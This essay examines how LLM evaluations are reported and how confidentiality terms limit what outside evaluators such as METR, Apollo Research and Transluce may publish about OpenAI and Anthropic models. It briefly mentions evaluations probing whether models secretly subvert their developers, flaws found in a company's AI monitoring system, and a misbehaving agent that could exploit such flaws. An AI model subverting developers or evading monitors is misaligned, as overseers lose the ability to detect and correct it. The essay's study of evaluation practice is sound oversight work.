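In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 that evaluate pipelines, meaning systems in which a language model works with other components such as a search engine or a chain of prompts. They checked each paper, its appendices and any linked repository for eight kinds of record and marked each kind as present, partial or missing, counting doubtful cases as missing. The table gives their results for four of the eight.

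| Record | Present: retrieval systems | Present: agents | Present: prompt chains | Missing: all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts or criteria for the judge | 48% | 31% | 44% | 37% |
| Judge model and settings | 59% | 42% | 53% | 27% |
| Intermediate traces | 18% | 29% | 21% | 61% |
| Randomness controls | 12% | 17% | 14% | 75% |

An intermediate trace, the closest thing in the survey to a transcript, logs what happened between the question and the answer, such as search results and tool calls. Randomness controls are seeds, a sampling method or a stated number of runs. The prompts given to the system itself were easier to find, appearing in 64% to 72% of papers depending on the type. On average, a paper fully reported 3.2 of the eight records.

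These figures are approximate. No whole number of papers out of 55 rounds to 61% or 37%, and 12% of the 15 retrieval papers is 1.8 papers. Pattnayak and Bhatia list the papers but not the marks they gave each one, so readers can't trace the discrepancy.

The survey covers conference papers and preprints that evaluated a pipeline and reported numbers, with the conference papers drawn from major venues. It does not describe a random draw, and its list contains many famous papers, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, so it can't give a rate for all papers of this kind. It is also only loosely relevant to audits of behaviour, because most of the papers introduce a new system and test how well it performs.

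Pattnayak and Bhatia tried to reconstruct the complete set-up of 20 of the papers from the text and appendix, ignoring any released code. They report success for two, but their rule required a paper to fully specify the model, its settings and the prompts. Their own breakdown shows that none of the 20 fully specified any of these, so the count should have been zero. Ignoring the code also makes the papers look harder to reconstruct than they are.

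They propose a card with ten fields as a minimum for every evaluation:

- type of system
- model, version and settings
- prompts for the system
- prompts or criteria for the judge
- judge model, version and decision procedure
- document collection searched
- tools and environment
- intermediate traces
- metrics and scoring procedure
- seeds, sampling and number of runs

A completed card would have given readers of the shopping audit most of the information needed to rerun it. The card has no field for a preregistration or for the label on each transcript, so it would not have exposed 40 wrong labels. Pattnayak and Bhatia wanted a format that authors could adopt easily, and deliberately did not add a requirement to release files.

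### Twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) begin *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on the same coding test differed by about ten percentage points. After an afternoon of reading, they could not decide which to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

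They then scored eight papers that introduced tests for agents and four that introduced ordinary question-and-answer or coding tests. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields, and its overall score is the average of its scores in the fields that apply.

| Field | What a high score requires | Agent tests | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
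| Harness | Software around the model, tools, stopping rule and exact environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Sampling method and number of attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named categories, with counts tied to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its test environment by a hash of its contents. Several gave a label such as "latest", which can point to different software a year later.

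Removing the harness field, which applies only to agent tests, would lower those tests' average slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36, so the field does not pull the average down as Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. The gap between agent tests and ordinary tests comes from the other fields, especially cost, which was scored inconsistently. MBPP, an ordinary test, got full marks for reporting the computing power used in training, while SWE-bench, an agent test, got zero for reporting the same kind of information. If MBPP had also got zero, the average for ordinary tests would have been 0.59.

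A reader can find these problems because Moghadasi and Ghaderi published every score, the rules behind it and a short justification. They also say that one person did the scoring in a single pass and that another scorer could reasonably move two or three scores in either direction.

The sample is small and consists of well-known papers. Three of the 15 papers originally planned were dropped, at least two of them because not enough of their text was accessible. The papers also introduced their benchmarks, so the scores don't describe how later researchers report results on those benchmarks. A recent paper using SWE-bench would probably include more detail about its harness than the original did.

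Every zero in the survey reflected an omission rather than a false statement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that the testing software write the record automatically at the end of each run, and they supply patches of about 30 lines that do this for two agent harnesses. This is a sensible remedy for forgetfulness, but it can't help evaluators whose contracts forbid publishing the record.

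### Evaluations inside AI companies

Evaluators who work with an AI company may see unreleased models, internal tests and a model's private reasoning. In return, they usually accept limits on what they publish. Outsiders can't rerun these evaluations, so the published report may be the only evidence they get.

The limits on what evaluators could publish varied widely during 2026, even for a single evaluator, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. In June it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its write-up began with a note that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post (METR, 2026). For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they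 had no editorial control.

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, accepted stricter terms when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

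A company can also influence a report without deleting anything. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack over three visits to OpenAI, and Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said their drafting and redactions were affected by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. An evaluator with full editorial rights could have the same worry.

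### The October dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", but in its principles for assessors it also asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In a letter that more than 200 researchers signed, evaluators listed independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions.

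Two people told Reuters, however, that in private negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports until they had established a working relationship. Anthropic therefore has the most control over the evaluators with the shortest record, whose independence the public has the least reason to assume.

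OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Two earlier arrangements were stricter. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's June post, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions in their summary of the monitoring test.

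The sources were anonymous and the talks were ongoing, so the report is better evidence of what the companies asked for in early October than of what they eventually agreed to. But Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. No agreed standard or legislation for independent reviews settled the matter. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how companies should arrange it.

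### The November agreements

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. "Embedded" means that the assessors work inside the company. The agreements differ in scope and length.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will send six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, according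 to the terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce, a non-profit that studies model behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar problems. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the review's terms. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, sees the report before release and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will report what access it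 requested and which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce for the review.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample the model at several stages of training, along with records of its behaviour. OpenAI and METR also plan a study of monitoring but have not agreed on its scope.

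Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire will publish some findings, but that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This makes its work closer to consultancy than to an audit.

The table compares the terms for publishing in four cases.

| Work | What OpenAI can control | What the evaluators can disclose about it |
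|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approval of the whole post | METR stated the condition in the post |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring test, July to August | Redactions from a broad summary | Not the redactions, unless OpenAI agrees |
| Apollo's pilot | Redaction of confidential evidence; attestation of what staff say | The effect of redactions, and any refusal to attest |
| Transluce's pilot | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected conclusions, and which access OpenAI refused |

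The right to disclose restrictions clearly improves on the summer's monitoring test. If Apollo reports that it found no subversion but that OpenAI removed the supporting evidence, readers at least know to give the finding less weight.

None of this amounts to the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, as Transluce itself says. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, the founder of a safety research group points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist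 yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

### Reasons for confidentiality, and what it costs readers

The companies' strongest argument concerns trade secrets. An assessor who has seen how OpenAI trains a model could reveal it to a rival, perhaps accidentally, especially if the assessor's organisation also works at that rival. Reuters describes two precautions under discussion: having employees observe the assessors at work, and barring assessors from embedding at two companies at once. Both address leaks without changing the report, but the second would make it harder for one team to compare companies by the same method.

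Security is a good reason to delay publication. If evaluators find a way around a monitoring system, publishing the details before the company has fixed the flaw would help anyone who wanted to exploit it, including a misbehaving agent with access to the web. This argument weakens after the repair, so it supports a set waiting period better than a permanent redaction. Transcripts can also contain dangerous instructions or private data that nobody should publish.

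Staff need some protection too, and they may speak more frankly if they know that an offhand remark will not appear in a public report. The attestation rule also gives OpenAI a chance to correct remarks that are wrong.

But the same rule gives the company a partial veto over evidence that exists only in people's memories. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test before a release. A skipped test leaves no results, so Apollo might struggle to confirm this independently. If OpenAI declined to attest, readers would learn that it had refused to confirm something, but not what. Three former OpenAI safety researchers, whom thezvi quotes, argue that the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They are judging how OpenAI might use its rights, since the assessors have yet to publish their reports.

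Trade secrets also include some of the facts a reader needs to judge a risk, a person with experience of past dealings told Reuters. Even a sample size can be both. Suppose Apollo reports that it found no attempt at subversion in a random sample of transcripts from internal use. If the sample had 300 transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If it had 30,000, the limit would be about 0.01%. OpenAI might regard the sample size as confidential because it gives some indication of how heavily the company uses its models. Without it, the finding would be almost impossible to interpret, even if Apollo disclosed the redaction.

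According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is useful, but outsiders can't enforce it. A company can nearly always find a legitimate reason to call a damaging detail confidential, and only people who have seen the detail can tell whether the reason is genuine.

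Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. This is right as a definition of independence, but it doesn't make the pilots worthless, because the alternative in November 2026 was probably no outside access to these records. The practical question is how much checking the public could regain without seeing the confidential material.

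### Registering the scope and criteria

An evaluator can publish its questions before it starts, even if most of the answers will be confidential. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or refute. The November pilot covers four such claims, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

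The claims are public, so readers can later check whether Apollo's reports cover all four, and Apollo has promised to list any questions it could not assess. But a full registration would also state what counts as an attempt, how Apollo will sample the transcripts, how many it will read and what result would refute the claim. Otherwise, someone could see a borderline case and then decide it was only a mistake by the model.

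In October, METR published a proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. When OpenAI later announced its agreement with METR for a narrower study, it acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than the proposal. Without the public proposal, outsiders would have had nothing to compare the agreement with.

If the developer might prepare for the detailed criteria, the evaluator can deposit a hash of them and withhold the criteria themselves until the work is over. An embedded team may also need to change its plan as it learns. Transluce, for example, can ask for more access during its six weeks. A dated record of deviations would allow for this, and most entries would reveal no secrets.

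### Depositing hashes of what stays secret

Suppose an evaluator runs the 50 shopping scenarios five times each on an unreleased model, and the company forbids publishing any of the 250 transcripts. The evaluator could still hash each transcript and deposit the hashes with an outside party on the day the runs finish. A court, regulator or second evaluator who later obtained the transcripts could check them against those hashes.

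The evaluator should add a long random string to each file before hashing it, and keep the string with the file. Otherwise, someone who guessed a short file's contents could confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. The evaluator may also need the company's permission to release the hashes, since in the monitoring test the evaluators' devices never left OpenAI's premises. This is a small request because a hash made this way reveals nothing about the text.

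The same method works for redacted reports. If the evaluator hashes each paragraph of the full report separately, readers can check that the published paragraphs match the original and count how many are missing. A single hash of the whole document would no longer match after any redaction, as with the anonymised plans in *ContextEcho*.

Hashes give the public nothing to read in the meantime, and they can't show that the company handed over everything. If the Hugging Face investigators had hashed what they had on the first visit, the list would have covered an incomplete set of files. It would have made the later additions easy to identify, but the investigators would still have had to notice the gaps. It would be better for the company to deposit hashes of its complete logs before the evaluators arrive. The evaluators could then check that they had received every file on the list, though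 they would still have to trust that the company had logged everything.

### A second reviewer

Another person with access could re-score some of the transcripts and publish the level of agreement without releasing the conversations. In the shopping example, a second reviewer might relabel a random 50 of the 250 transcripts and disagree with three labels. The published disagreement rate would be about 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 16%.

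Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete findings without redactions. Transluce can also raise disputes over redactions or access with the committee. This lets someone outside OpenAI's management compare the full and public versions. The check is only partial, because the committee receives findings, not transcripts it could re-score, and it belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI.

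An outside reviewer would be more convincing if the company did not choose them. But the company would then have to show its secrets to more people, which is what worries it. As a compromise, the company could reject candidates for stated reasons, such as a job at a rival, and the evaluator could publish how many it rejected.

### Publishing samples

A few transcripts from a confidential evaluation can show readers what the evaluator means by words such as "deception", which a summary can't do. Readers who want an error rate need a random sample, and redactions can bias that sample if the company removes the most serious cases. The evaluator should therefore report how many transcripts it drew, how many the company withheld, and the labels of the withheld ones.

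Because Transluce is restricted to released models, outsiders could run any prompts it publishes and compare the results. However, they wouldn't have the raw reasoning that Transluce's staff can read, and OpenAI may have updated the model since the original test. They also couldn't check anything about the models OpenAI hasn't released, for which they depend most on the evaluator.
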